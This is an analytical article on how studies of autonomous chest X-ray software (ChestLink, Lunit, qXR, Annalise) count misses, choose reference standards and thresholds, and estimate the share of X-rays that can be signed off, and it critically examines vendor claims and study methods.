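One chest radiologist graded the misses and could see the patients' earlier X-rays, but didn't know whether the software or the original report had missed the finding. A grader who knew, and who distrusted the software, might judge its misses more harshly than a colleague's. But other graders might disagree about which misses are critical, and the grade may depend on what the finding turns out to be. For example, one of the critical misses was a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless patch of thickening on the lining of the lung.

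Other studies use the same words differently. Schalekamp and colleagues used five categories: normal, clinically irrelevant (such as a pacemaker), clinically relevant (such as an enlarged heart), urgent (such as consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung) and critical (such as a collapsed lung). They reported that the software missed no critical findings at either threshold. But it missed the mass at the root of the left lung, which they classed as urgent. In Denmark, this mass would almost certainly have counted as critical, because any radiologist who saw it would have asked for a CT scan. A vendor's claim of "no critical misses" therefore means little unless the vendor also defines "critical".

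The Dutch study also shows how much the grading of findings affects the negative predictive value. At the strict threshold, this value was 81% when every abnormality counted as a miss, 94% when clinically irrelevant findings did not count, and 98% when only urgent and critical findings did. The last two figures exclude X-rays with lesser findings from the calculation. If those X-rays are instead counted as correct normal reports, the share of normal reports that are wrong falls from 19.1% to 4.8% and 1.3% under the two narrower definitions.

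### Reference standards from cheapest to most expensive

Someone still has to decide whether the finding is there, and papers are often vague about how this was done. Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025), in *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms*, reviewed studies of lung cancer detection and found that 37% did not fully report their reference standard. Vasilev and colleagues rated five of the 11 studies of autonomous sorting they reviewed at high risk of bias. In three of the five, one concern was that the researchers had not judged all the X-rays by the same standard.

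The method that takes the least human work is to extract labels from old reports with language-processing software, so that nobody has to look at the images or read the reports. If the software labels a normal report as abnormal, for example because it fails to detect the "no" in "no sign of pneumonia", the AI can be counted as missing a finding that was never there. If it labels an abnormal report as normal, a real miss can go uncounted. Large language models should make both errors less often. According to the review *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025), they can produce accurate labels from a report and a suitable prompt, while older tools needed custom training for each use. But even labels that match the reports perfectly would repeat any mistakes in them.

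A person can read the original reports instead, which removes most label errors. These reports guided the patient's actual care, and the radiologists who wrote them knew the symptoms and often had a side view or an earlier X-ray. But if the radiologist saw something that was not there or mentioned something harmless, an AI that called the X-ray normal is wrongly counted as having missed a finding. If the radiologist and the AI both overlooked a finding, the miss is not counted. Plesner and colleagues compared the original reports with the judgement of chest specialists and found that only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays had been reported as abnormal. Radiologists leave out many harmless findings on purpose, so the figure for critical abnormalities is a fairer measure of their accuracy. It was 93.5%, with 39 of 597 critically abnormal X-rays not reported as abnormal.

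A hospital can also have one radiologist reread the images. This catches some errors in the original reports but adds the auditor's own. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* covered 25,104 X-rays at two hospitals. An external radiologist working for the AI vendor reviewed 5,289 disagreements between the software and the reports and found 47 clinically relevant misses, about a third more than the 35 that the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 disagreements the external radiologist had dismissed, so any findings wrongly dismissed were not counted. An auditor who reads only X-rays the software has signed off, like those who checked red dot's reports in the two NHS trusts, also knows what the software decided and may agree with it too readily.

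A much stronger standard is to have two chest radiologists read every X-ray without seeing the software's answer, as both Danish studies did. Two readers are less likely than one to overlook a finding, and the software's answer can't influence them. Both can still miss a faint shadow. They also tend to record small findings that a busy colleague would leave out, which inflates the number of misses unless the study has a category for unremarkable X-rays.

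When two radiologists disagree, a third can decide, as in the Danish studies, or a panel can vote. This gives every X-ray a definite label but hides how doubtful some labels are. In the Dutch study, three of the four urgent misses at the strict threshold were considered urgent by only two of the three radiologists. The Dutch readers could also see the original report, which gave them useful background but may have led them to repeat its mistakes. A third method is for two radiologists to discuss each case until they agree. The more senior or confident reader may then prevail, and nobody can calculate afterwards how often they would have disagreed.

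CT shows what is in the chest better than any reading of an X-ray, but it also finds many things that no reader could have seen on an X-ray. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,707 X-rays with CT scans taken within two weeks of them, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, and the radiologists classed 44.6% of them as not apparent on the X-ray. The share was 75% for nodules, partly because the researchers put every nodule smaller than 6 mm in that group. These small nodules made up 433 of the 588 nodules in it. If a study counted every CT finding that the software didn't report as a miss, the misses would include nodules that a radiologist would have missed too.

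The usual solution is to count only CT findings that are also visible on the X-ray. But the radiologists who judge this have already seen the CT and know where to look, so they may call a shadow visible that nobody would have noticed otherwise. Another problem is that people who get a CT scan are more likely to be ill than other X-ray patients, as Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, which used this method on 940 patients at four hospitals. This especially affects studies of autonomous reporting, because few patients with a normal X-ray go on to have a CT, and those who do probably had worrying symptoms.

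Health screening programmes that give everyone both an X-ray and a CT scan can avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, studied 5,887 people who had both within a month, of whom 618 (10.5%) had something on CT that needed further tests or treatment. The software did worse when all of these findings were counted than when the count included only those a radiologist had also seen on the X-ray. Researchers should report both results, because GPs can use the result for all CT findings to judge how far to trust a normal X-ray, while the result for visible findings is a fairer test of the software.

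The slowest standard is to wait and see who is diagnosed with a disease. It does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, and it counts what matters most to patients. NICE's *Approach to evidence generation* suggests that studies of AI-assisted reading use follow-up CT as the reference standard and also collect missed cancers among people who were not sent for CT. However, later diagnosis leaves out disease that is never diagnosed, such as a mild pneumonia that clears up by itself. It also wrongly counts a miss when a tumour was too small to see on the X-ray or had not yet developed.

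Follow-up can be too short even for cancer. The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), included X-rays taken up to the end of December 2024 and followed patients until 5 June 2025. The last patients were therefore followed for about 156 days, but cancers missed by both the AI and the radiologist took a median of 177 days to diagnose. Some cancers missed late in the trial had probably not been diagnosed when follow-up ended.

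A comparison of seven AI products on 5,235 consecutive patients counted only cancers that specialist teams had diagnosed and that were visible on the X-ray. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that 1.4% of the patients had such a cancer. The products' sensitivity for these cancers ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, according to Hall (2026). The products were used to detect cancer, not to sign off normal X-rays, so the figures are not miss rates for autonomous reporting. But they show why sensitivity for "any abnormality" is not enough. Suppose 500 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and 14 of those show a cancer. Software that passed five of the 14 as normal and made no other mistake would still have a sensitivity of 99% for any abnormality.

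### How 202 misses became nine in Oulu

The Finnish study combined several of these standards. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays of primary care patients in Oulu from 2019 and 2020. They excluded children, pregnant women, poor-quality images and any view not taken from back to front, which left 9,579 X-rays. ChestLink classified 1,701 of these as normal.

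To check whether the AI was right, the researchers used language software that recognises 75 findings in radiologists' reports. The software classified the reports for 1,499 of the 1,701 X-rays as normal and 202 as abnormal. The researchers removed 46 of the 202 because the software had misclassified the report, leaving 156 discordant cases. Two radiologists reviewed the images from these cases and agreed that 147 showed nothing significant. The other nine were misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight increases in lung density and one small collection of fluid around a lung.

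| What counted as a miss | Misses | Per signed-off X-ray | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software label says the report is abnormal | 202 of 1,701 | 11.9% | 96.1% |
| Same, without label errors | 156 of 1,701 | 9.2% | 96.9% |
| Consensus reading finds something significant | 9 of 1,701 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

ChestLink signed off the same 1,701 X-rays throughout. The researchers published only the last sensitivity, but the other two can be calculated from their counts. Because there were so few misses, the true rate behind the 0.5% could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.0%.

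Removing the label errors was clearly right, since a program's mislabeling of a normal report as abnormal is not evidence about ChestLink's accuracy. The researchers also checked for the opposite error by reading the reports of all 1,499 supposedly normal cases, and found eight in which the radiologist had described something abnormal. Counting these brings the total to 164 discordant cases, or 9.6% of the sign-offs, but the consensus readers dismissed all eight as well.

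The consensus reading had a much larger effect and is harder to judge. The two radiologists reasoned that a chest X-ray in primary care is meant to rule out treatable disease. That is sensible, and it justifies dismissing healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lung's lining and thin strips of collapsed lung, all of which were among the 147. But they also dismissed cases where they thought the original radiologist had read too much into the image. Three of the eight late additions were suspected consolidations around the airways, which the two radiologists judged to be normal or insignificant. One of the nine confirmed misses has a very similar description, as a density around the airways that might be bronchopneumonia. The images may have looked quite different, but a slightly stricter pair of readers could have counted 20 or 30 misses.

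The readers also had information that could have biased them. They reviewed only the 156 X-rays that ChestLink had called normal and a colleague had called abnormal, and the paper mentions no attempt to hide this from them. Mixing in X-rays that ChestLink had flagged would have been a simple precaution, and would also have shown whether the readers were equally lenient when leniency did not help the software.

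Some findings, such as changes in the vertebrae or fluid at the back of the chest, were visible only on the side view. The researchers counted these findings as insignificant because ChestLink could not yet analyse side views. That is fair for testing how well ChestLink reads front views, but a hospital also needs to know whether patients would lose findings that a radiologist had reported, as these patients would have. The medical significance of a finding does not depend on which images the software can read. The study should have graded these cases like any others and listed them separately. Nine significant findings among them would have been enough to double the number of misses.

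One of the five authors worked for Oxipit, which supplied both ChestLink and the software that labelled the reports. The two consensus readers were also authors, although they worked for the university and its hospital. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the reading, though it doesn't prove that the count is wrong. The paper's supplement shows the nine confirmed misses, but outsiders would learn more from seeing the 147 dismissed images.

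The researchers applied the lenient standard only to X-rays that ChestLink had signed off as normal. Another 4,926 X-rays were labelled abnormal and flagged by ChestLink, and these stayed abnormal even if they showed only a healed rib fracture. This makes ChestLink look better at recognising normal X-rays than it was. The published specificity is 36.4%, but it would be about 27% if a third of those 4,926 X-rays also showed nothing significant.

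### Double misses

The most serious gap in the Oulu study is that, of the 1,499 X-rays that both ChestLink and the original report called normal, the researchers re-examined only the eight images with a mislabelled report. For the rest, they reread only the reports. If both the radiologist and ChestLink had missed a tumour, the study counted the X-ray as a correct sign-off. Schalekamp and colleagues make the same criticism, saying that having experts review only the disagreements biased ChestLink's results.

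Statisticians call this method discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against it in its guidance on diagnostic tests. The guidance gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have a disease. A new test finds 44 of the 51, a true sensitivity of 86.3%. The existing test also misses six of the seven patients the new test misses. Suppose researchers use a perfect third test to check only the nine people on whom the two tests disagree, and correct the results accordingly. The six patients both tests missed still count as healthy, and the new test appears to find 45 of 46 patients, a sensitivity of 97.8%.

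The method can only improve the apparent agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise it. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity from the disagreements alone. It recommends publishing the original counts and, if researchers want to estimate true sensitivity, applying the reference standard to at least some of the cases where the two tests agreed.

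Double misses are common enough to matter, because software and radiologists tend to have trouble with the same faint or hidden findings. In the first Danish study, the only critical miss was in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, and the original report had also described his X-ray as normal. The researchers counted this miss only because specialists had read every image. With the Oulu method, the study would have reported no critical misses. In LungIMPACT, 55 lung cancers were in patients whose X-ray the AI had called normal. The radiologist had also missed 33 of these cancers, though some may not have been visible.

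In Oulu, only nine double misses among the 1,499 X-rays, or one in 167, would double the miss rate per signed-off X-ray to 1.1%. Sensitivity would hardly change, falling from 99.8% to 99.6%, because its denominator includes nearly 5,000 abnormal X-rays. ChestLink also flagged 2,952 X-rays that were labelled normal, and some of these may have shown disease that the radiologist had overlooked. The study counts those as false alarms, although ChestLink was right to flag them. Correcting this would improve ChestLink's specificity and slightly raise its sensitivity, but it would not make its normal reports any safer.

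Rereading a random sample of the agreed normals would have shown roughly how many double misses there were. If two radiologists had reread 300 of the 1,499 and found nothing significant, the true share of double misses would probably be below 1%, which means at most about 15 in the whole group and, with the nine known misses added, a miss rate of at most 1.4%. If they had found three, the best estimate would be 15 double misses, with a plausible range from about three to 43, and narrowing that range would take a larger sample.

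The sample has to be random, because picking out suspicious images would overstate the miss rate. The readers should also see the images mixed with abnormal ones, without the software's result or the original report. If they know that an X-ray has already been called normal twice, they may overlook the same shadow. Even careful readers can't find everything on an X-ray, so an image with a tumour they can't see will still count as a correct sign-off until a CT scan or a later diagnosis reveals the tumour.

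## Estimating how many X-rays could be signed off

A hospital can find out how many X-rays the software would sign off by running it on past X-rays and counting those that score below the threshold. This doesn't require a reference standard. Counting the misses takes expert readers, but the hospital can get a first estimate by checking the low-scoring X-rays against their original reports and the patients' later records.

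Staff first extract a set of consecutive X-rays, ideally covering a whole year, because winter brings more pneumonia and so fewer normal X-rays. The software then removes the images outside its scope and scores the rest at the threshold the hospital intends to use. Language software or a person sorts the old reports into normal and abnormal. A radiologist reviews the discordant cases, which are X-rays that the software signed off but whose reports were abnormal. Staff can also check what happened to the patient afterwards, for example whether a cancer was found.

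The hospital should divide the sign-offs by all the chest X-rays it takes, including those the software can't process. In the study by Schalekamp and colleagues, the 314 sign-offs were 18.8% of the 1,670 X-rays they analysed, but 15.1% once they added back the bedside, children's and incomplete images. They had also left out 462 repeat X-rays of the same patients. If the software had signed off none of those, the share would have been 12.4%.

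### A formula for the sign-off share

A result from one hospital does not transfer directly to another with different patients. The following formula helps with the adjustment:

sign-off share = share of normals × specificity + share of abnormals × (1 − sensitivity)

The term before the plus sign is the share of X-rays that are normal and correctly signed off, and the term after it is the share that are abnormal but signed off by mistake. In the 2023 Danish study, 28.1% of the X-rays were normal, specificity was 28.0% and sensitivity was 99.1%. Correct sign-offs therefore made up 7.8% of all X-rays and misses 0.7%, for a total of 8.5% signed off.

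When sensitivity is high, few abnormal X-rays are signed off, so the sign-off share is roughly the share of normal X-rays multiplied by the specificity. If 28% of a hospital's X-rays are normal, even perfect software could sign off only 28%, and any product that signs off more must be passing abnormal X-rays. At the vendor's default threshold, the software in the Dutch study signed off 45% of the X-rays, although only 29% were normal. By the study's strict standard, 311 of the 753 X-rays it signed off were abnormal.

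Two NHS evaluations of Qure.ai's qXR show how the patient mix affects the share of X-rays classed as normal. In East Kent, qXR classed 39% as normal, according to the counts in Vasilev and colleagues' review. At Frimley Health, it classed 67% as normal. Specificity was almost the same, at 79% and 76%, but half of the East Kent X-rays were normal, compared with 88% at Frimley.

The definition of normal affects the formula's inputs but not its result. In the Dutch study, 479 X-rays were completely normal and another 332 had only clinically irrelevant findings. Counting both groups as normal raises the share of normals from 29% to 49% and lowers specificity from 53% to 37%, but the software still signs off the same 314 X-rays. A hospital that takes specificity from one study and the share of normals from another must therefore check that both used the same definition.

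Specificity can also vary with the patients, as it did with age in the English study of red dot. According to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, ChestLink's specificity ranged from 10% to 55%, depending on the data set, in tests on about a million X-rays. At a hospital where 45% of X-rays are normal, software with specificity in that range would sign off about 5% to 25% of all its X-rays. The formula can narrow the estimate, but the hospital still needs to run the software on its own X-rays.

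### ChestLink in four Danish hospitals

The Danish study is the most careful published test of ChestLink, because specialists read every X-ray without seeing the AI's output. Plesner and colleagues collected consecutive X-rays of adults from January 2020 at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. The patients came from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics, and their median age was 69. ChestLink could use the side view as well as the front view, but not earlier X-rays.

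The AI correctly signed off 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28.0%, with a plausible range from 24% to 33%. This was 7.8% of all 1,529 X-rays. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives 11.6% for outpatients and 6.2% for emergency patients. If specificity was 28% in both groups, about 41% of the outpatients and 22% of the emergency patients had normal X-rays. This difference in the share of normal X-rays could plausibly explain the whole gap, especially as the researchers found no significant difference in specificity between the four hospitals, although their shares of outpatients differed.

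ChestLink caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays (1,090 of 1,100), while the clinical reports described 72.3% as abnormal (779 of 1,078). This makes the radiologists look much worse than they were, because 190 of the 299 abnormal X-rays that their reports called normal had only unremarkable findings. The radiologists also recognised 91.8% of the normal X-rays, while ChestLink recognised 28.0%. Plesner and colleagues consider the comparison meaningless, because ChestLink is set to avoid misses even if that means a very large number of false alarms. They think a radiologist could probably match its sensitivity by working in the same way, but a hospital would have little use for reports that called most normal X-rays abnormal.

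A doctor cannot tell from the 99.1% how far to trust ChestLink's normal reports. By the strict standard, ten of the 130 (7.7%) were wrong, and with so few sign-offs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. If the nine unremarkable cases are not counted as errors, only one of the 130 was wrong, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The study is large enough to show that ChestLink catches nearly all abnormal X-rays in such hospitals, but too small to show how often its normal reports miss something serious.

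The remaining miss seems to contradict a statement by Louis Plesner, the study's first author. He said in RSNA's press release that the team had not found a single X-ray on which the software "made a major mistake". Yet the software had classified one of the 617 X-rays in the critical category as normal.

The category reflects the type of disease, in this case pneumonia, whereas Plesner was presumably thinking of how visible it was. The X-ray showed only very faint spots, mainly in the lower lungs, and a slight loss of the heart's right edge. The original report had also called the X-ray normal, and the pneumonia became clear on a CT scan five hours later. Missing it was understandable, but the man was still ill, so a hospital should count it as a miss.

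Radiologists would not necessarily have done better on the other misses. RSNA published images of four of the nine unremarkable cases, and radiologists had originally reported all four as normal. So for at least five of the ten misses, the referring doctor would have received the same result from an autonomous report as from the radiologist's.

### The Birmingham audit

The largest test of ChestLink on past X-rays comes from University Hospitals Birmingham, an English NHS trust. The trust took nearly 200,000 chest X-rays in 2018, of which 141,597 were within ChestLink's scope. ChestLink signed off 14,820 of these, or 10.5%. The original reports described 593 of the 14,820 (4.0%) as abnormal.

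In an interview on Oxipit's website, Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the audit, described the 10.5% as a reduction in the yearly workload. But that percentage excludes the X-rays that ChestLink could not process. As a share of all the nearly 200,000 X-rays, the reduction is about 7.5%. Kale also said that the sign-offs made up 23.4% of the just over 63,000 normal X-rays. That figure appears to include the 593 discordant cases, and without them specificity was about 22.5%.

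A consultant radiologist then reviewed the discordant cases. Kale reported that the discordance rate fell from 4% to 1%, and concluded that ChestLink missed only 1% of the cases that should count as abnormal. The 1% must refer to the sign-offs, which would mean about 150 misses. The trust had roughly 78,000 X-rays with abnormal reports, and 1% of those would be about 780, more than all the discordant cases. 150 misses is only about 0.2% of the abnormal X-rays, so Kale's wording makes ChestLink's sensitivity sound worse than it was. The 1% figure also makes ChestLink's normal reports sound safer than the raw comparison did, because a single reader resolved three quarters of the disagreements in its favour.

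AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises later figures from a talk by Sonam Vadera, a medical student at the trust. Of 82,761 X-rays, 37,048 had normal reports. ChestLink signed off 9,821, or 11.9% of the total, and 426 of these were discordant. The team judged 15 of the 426 to be clinically significant, which is 0.15% of the sign-offs, or one in 655. With only 15 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.09% to 0.25%.

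The three rates after comparison and review therefore answer different questions:

| What counts as a miss | Share of sign-offs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The original report describes an abnormality | 4.0% | 593 of 14,820 |
| A consultant confirms an abnormality | about 1% | about 150 of 14,820 |
| The team judges the miss clinically significant | 0.15% | 15 of 9,821 |

The last row comes from the smaller set. AuntMinnie's summary doesn't explain why the size changed or define "clinically significant". One could reasonably read the table as a series of narrower definitions, as in Oulu, but only a full paper could confirm this.

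No such paper appears to have come out. *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025) is the audit's formal publication. It is one of 125 items in a supplement to a journal of the Royal College of Radiologists, which suggests it is a conference abstract. A hospital considering ChestLink should ask the team for the list of the 15 significant misses and the rules the reviewer used to dismiss the others.

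It should also ask whether anyone reread the X-rays on which ChestLink and the original report agreed. Kale described a closer look only at the disagreements, so the audit, like the Finnish study, probably couldn't detect findings that both had missed. In the smaller set, 9,395 of the X-rays ChestLink signed off also had a normal original report. If both had missed a significant finding on one in every 1,000 of these, that would add nine to the 15 known misses and bring the rate to about 0.25%.

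The age of the X-rays could help with this, because patients X-rayed in 2018 have years of later records. Kale described this as the main strength of a study of past data. The team has been modelling what would have happened to patients if ChestLink had missed their diagnosis. The later records could also reveal cancers that both ChestLink and the radiologist missed. However, a hospital's patients and X-ray machines change, so an estimate based on 2018 X-rays may not apply now. Kale thought going straight to full use might be a step too far and wanted to run ChestLink in the background first.

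### Other products sign off more

In the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, 29% of X-rays were normal, about the same as the 28% among the Danish patients. Yet Lunit's software signed off 18.8% of the X-rays analysed, more than twice ChestLink's share, with a specificity of 53%.

Part of the gap may come from a better product or from younger patients (median age 61), but the two systems also ran at different levels of caution. The Dutch researchers chose their stricter threshold so that the software would flag 95% of the abnormal X-rays, while ChestLink flagged 99.1% in Denmark. By the strict standard, misses alone accounted for 3.6 of the 18.8 percentage points. The researchers also used the same X-rays to set this threshold and to measure the result. A hospital would have to set the threshold in advance, and the software might then sign off more or fewer X-rays, with more or fewer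 misses.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* tested qXR at Frimley Health on a random sample of 522 X-rays from patients whom GPs and outpatient clinics had referred to six hospitals. Two radiologists classed 458 as normal and 64 as abnormal. They counted an X-ray as normal if it needed no follow-up, a broader definition than the Danish one. qXR classed 348 X-rays (67%) as normal, 346 of them correctly. It missed a fullness at the root of the right lung, which a later CT scan showed to be harmless, and a faint shadow in the upper left chest, which turned out to be cancer.

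One cancer in 348 normal reports would be hard to accept, but the true rate can't be estimated reliably from a single case. With only 64 abnormal X-rays, sensitivity could be anywhere from 89% to 99.6%. The researchers found that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would have caught both misses and left the software signing off about 46% of the X-rays. A newer version of qXR detected the shadow on the cancer patient's X-ray. This is weak evidence that the new version is safer, because the researchers tested it on a known failure, but it shows that an estimate applies only to the version tested.

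The Frimley figures would be lower on a ward, where fewer X-rays are normal. The researchers calculated that if only a quarter of the X-rays were normal, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 89% of the software's normal reports would be right, instead of 99.4%. By the formula, qXR would then sign off about 21% of the X-rays. Five of the seven researchers worked for Qure.ai, though the two radiologists who set the reference standard did not see the software's answers.

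### An average that hospitals should not use

The review by Vasilev and colleagues, published in January 2026, combines 11 studies covering nearly three million X-rays. It gives the average share of "autonomously triaged" X-rays as 42.3%, far above the results from Birmingham and Denmark. There are several reasons not to plan with this figure, even though the size of the review makes it seem more reliable.

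The review calls 42.3% a weighted average, but it is the plain mean of the 12 percentages in its table (one study supplied two data sets), so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by size would give about 77%, almost entirely because of two huge screening data sets from India and the United Arab Emirates, and neither average describes an ordinary hospital.

Some of the counts behind the review's average specificity of 94.8% are also wrong. The researchers calculated most of the counts from published percentages. For the Dutch study, they got 225 abnormal and 1,445 normal X-rays, but the study reports 1,191 abnormal and 479 normal. For an earlier English study of red dot, they give a specificity of 98.3%. Keski-Filppula and colleagues say red dot removed 24.9% of the normal X-rays in that study, which fits the study's 584 sign-offs much better.

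The entry for Moscow is doubtful too. It shows 575,549 preventive X-rays, 45% of them abnormal, and no false alarms. According to the review's introduction, 1% to 20% of screening X-rays are usually abnormal. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software left to a human. Yuriy Vasilev also led the Moscow study, and the review recommends its sign-off share of 54.8% as a practical benchmark.

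The Birmingham audit provides a test of the review's averages. About 45% of the trust's X-rays had normal reports. With the review's average sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8%, the formula predicts that software would sign off about 44% of them. ChestLink signed off 10.5%. Screening does allow far more sign-offs than hospital work, as the review says, but a hospital can't use the review's averages to predict how many to expect.

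### How the results compare with Oxipit's 15% to 40%

The table below shows all sign-offs, right or wrong, as a share of the X-rays the software processed. Most of these shares would be lower if out-of-scope X-rays were included.

| Study | Product | Patients | Share of normals | Specificity | Sign-off share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | ChestLink | Four Danish hospitals, all departments | 28% | 28% | 8.5% |
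| Birmingham audit | ChestLink | English NHS trust | 45% | about 22.5% | 10.5% |
| Birmingham, later figures | ChestLink | Same trust, 82,761 X-rays | 45% | 25% | 11.9% |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | ChestLink | Finnish primary care | 48% | 36% | 17.8% |
| Dyer and colleagues | red dot | Nine English hospital sites | 44% | 40% | 18.5% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, stricter threshold | Lunit | Two Dutch hospitals | 29% | 53% | 18.8% |
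| Frimley Health | qXR | GP and outpatient referrals | 88% | 76% | 67% |
| Visa screening, from Vasilev and colleagues | qXR | Migrants in the United Arab Emirates | 98.5% | 72.5% | 71.5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the products, because the studies defined normal differently and accepted different numbers of misses. In the second Danish study, for instance, the same software had specificities of 24.5%, 47.1% and 52.7% at three thresholds. The visa screening row also depends on the review's counts, which may contain further errors.

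Oxipit estimates that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, according to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*. The share was below that range in both hospital trials of ChestLink and just inside it in primary care in Oulu, at 17.8%, or 17.7% without the nine confirmed misses. At the specificity found in Denmark, more than half of a hospital's X-rays would have to be normal for ChestLink to reach 15%. At the specificity found in Oulu, it could not reach 40% even if every X-ray were normal.

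The 40% probably comes from health checks. A Lithuanian clinic reported that ChestLink could handle 26% of all its chest X-rays and 40% of those from health checks, in a press release reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*. The people checked include employees, drivers and travellers, who are presumably mostly well and often young. The figure is credible for them, but a hospital full of elderly patients with heart failure should expect a much lower one.

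Oxipit has also changed what the 40% refers to. On its product page, Oxipit promises to automate up to 40% of the "reporting workflow", while its *UKIO 2024 highlights* refers to up to 40% of normal studies. In Birmingham, 40% of normal studies would be about 18% of the X-rays that ChestLink processed, which is still well above the 10.5% that it signed off.

If a hospital used the software only for GP patients, it could sign off a higher percentage of the X-rays the software reads, but it might sign off fewer in total. Suppose a trust takes 140,000 X-rays a year, of which GPs request 40,000. Signing off 18% of the GP X-rays would remove 7,200 from radiologists' workload, while signing off 10.5% of all X-rays would remove 14,700. The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of X-rays signed off because, as Schalekamp and colleagues point out, radiologists read normal X-rays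 faster than abnormal ones.

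## Choosing the confidence threshold

The same software can sign off 9% or 21% of the same X-rays as normal, depending on the threshold. A higher threshold leaves radiologists with fewer X-rays to read, but the additional X-rays signed off are ones the software rated as less clearly normal, so a larger share of them show disease.

Schalekamp and colleagues tested two thresholds and found that the share of sign-offs with urgent findings rose sharply at the looser one. At the stricter threshold, the AI signed off 314 X-rays as normal, and 1.3% of them had urgent findings. The vendor's default threshold added 439 sign-offs, of which only 188 were normal, 157 had clinically irrelevant findings, 70 had clinically relevant ones and 24 (5.5%) had urgent ones. The average urgent rate for all 753 sign-offs at the default threshold was 3.7%, which understates the risk among the added X-rays.

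### Three thresholds in four Danish hospitals

Louis Plesner's group measured this trade-off at higher sensitivities in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They used consecutive X-rays from the first 12 days of January 2020, one from each of 1,961 adults with a median age of 72. There were 1,231 remarkable X-rays (counted here as abnormal) and 730 unremarkable ones.

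The researchers used Annalise.ai's Enterprise CXR software off-label, meaning for a purpose outside its approval. According to RSNA, the vendor rescaled the software's scores for the 85 remarkable findings to a common range and used the highest as the abnormality score. The researchers then calculated the specificity at three sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays missed | Specificity | Signed off | Share of all X-rays | Share of normal reports that are wrong |
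|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 24.5% (179 of 730) | 180 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 12 | 47.1% (344 of 730) | 356 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 25 | 52.7% (385 of 730) | 410 | 20.9% | 6.1% |

The sensitivities and specificities are published figures, and the other numbers are calculated from them. Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% adds 165 correct sign-offs and 11 misses, or 15 correct sign-offs for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% adds only 41 correct sign-offs and 13 misses, or about three for each additional miss.

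Plesner said in RSNA's press release that the software could have reported more than 20% of all X-rays autonomously. Of the three published thresholds, only the loosest reaches that figure, and only if the count includes abnormal X-rays that the software wrongly reported as normal. Those it correctly reported as normal make up 19.6% of all X-rays.

### A fixed target sensitivity

The simplest rule is to choose a sensitivity in advance, such as 99%, and find the threshold that gives it. The hospital collects X-rays known to be abnormal and raises the threshold until 1% of them score below it. This rule is easy to write into a contract, and it fits Nash and colleagues' advice to put sensitivity before specificity in autonomous use. Oxipit quoted a sensitivity of 99% when it announced ChestLink's certificate.

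A hospital with 50,000 abnormal X-rays a year would miss 500 of them at 99% sensitivity. A 99% sensitivity requirement also doesn't distinguish between 500 small, harmless findings and 500 cancers, so a hospital that uses it needs a separate limit for serious misses.

### No more serious misses than radiologists make

One way to set that limit is to compare the software with radiologists. The radiologists' original reports had described 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The Danish researchers chose the threshold at which the software also missed 158, then compared the two sets of misses by grade.

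| Grade of miss | Software | Original reports | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) | 0.46 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) | 0.11 |
| All | 158 (12.8%) | 158 (12.8%) | |

The software made almost twice as many critical misses as the radiologists. If it were no more prone to them, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 100. Chance could easily explain the other two differences.

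Equal sensitivity did not mean equal safety, because sensitivity counts every miss equally. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an X-ray in light of the patient's situation, which the software does not know. A radiologist may leave out a harmless finding on purpose and look harder for a dangerous one. The software's score reflects how strongly the image suggests any of the 85 findings, not how much the finding matters, so a faint tumour can score lower than an obvious but minor abnormality.

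At sensitivities of 95.4% and above, the software made no more critical misses than the radiology reports. At 95.4%, it missed about 57 abnormal X-rays, 14 of them critical. Raising the sensitivity from 87.2% to 95.4% removed about two thirds of the less serious misses but only half of the critical ones. One possible reason is that the software rated many of the critical misses as normal with high confidence, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

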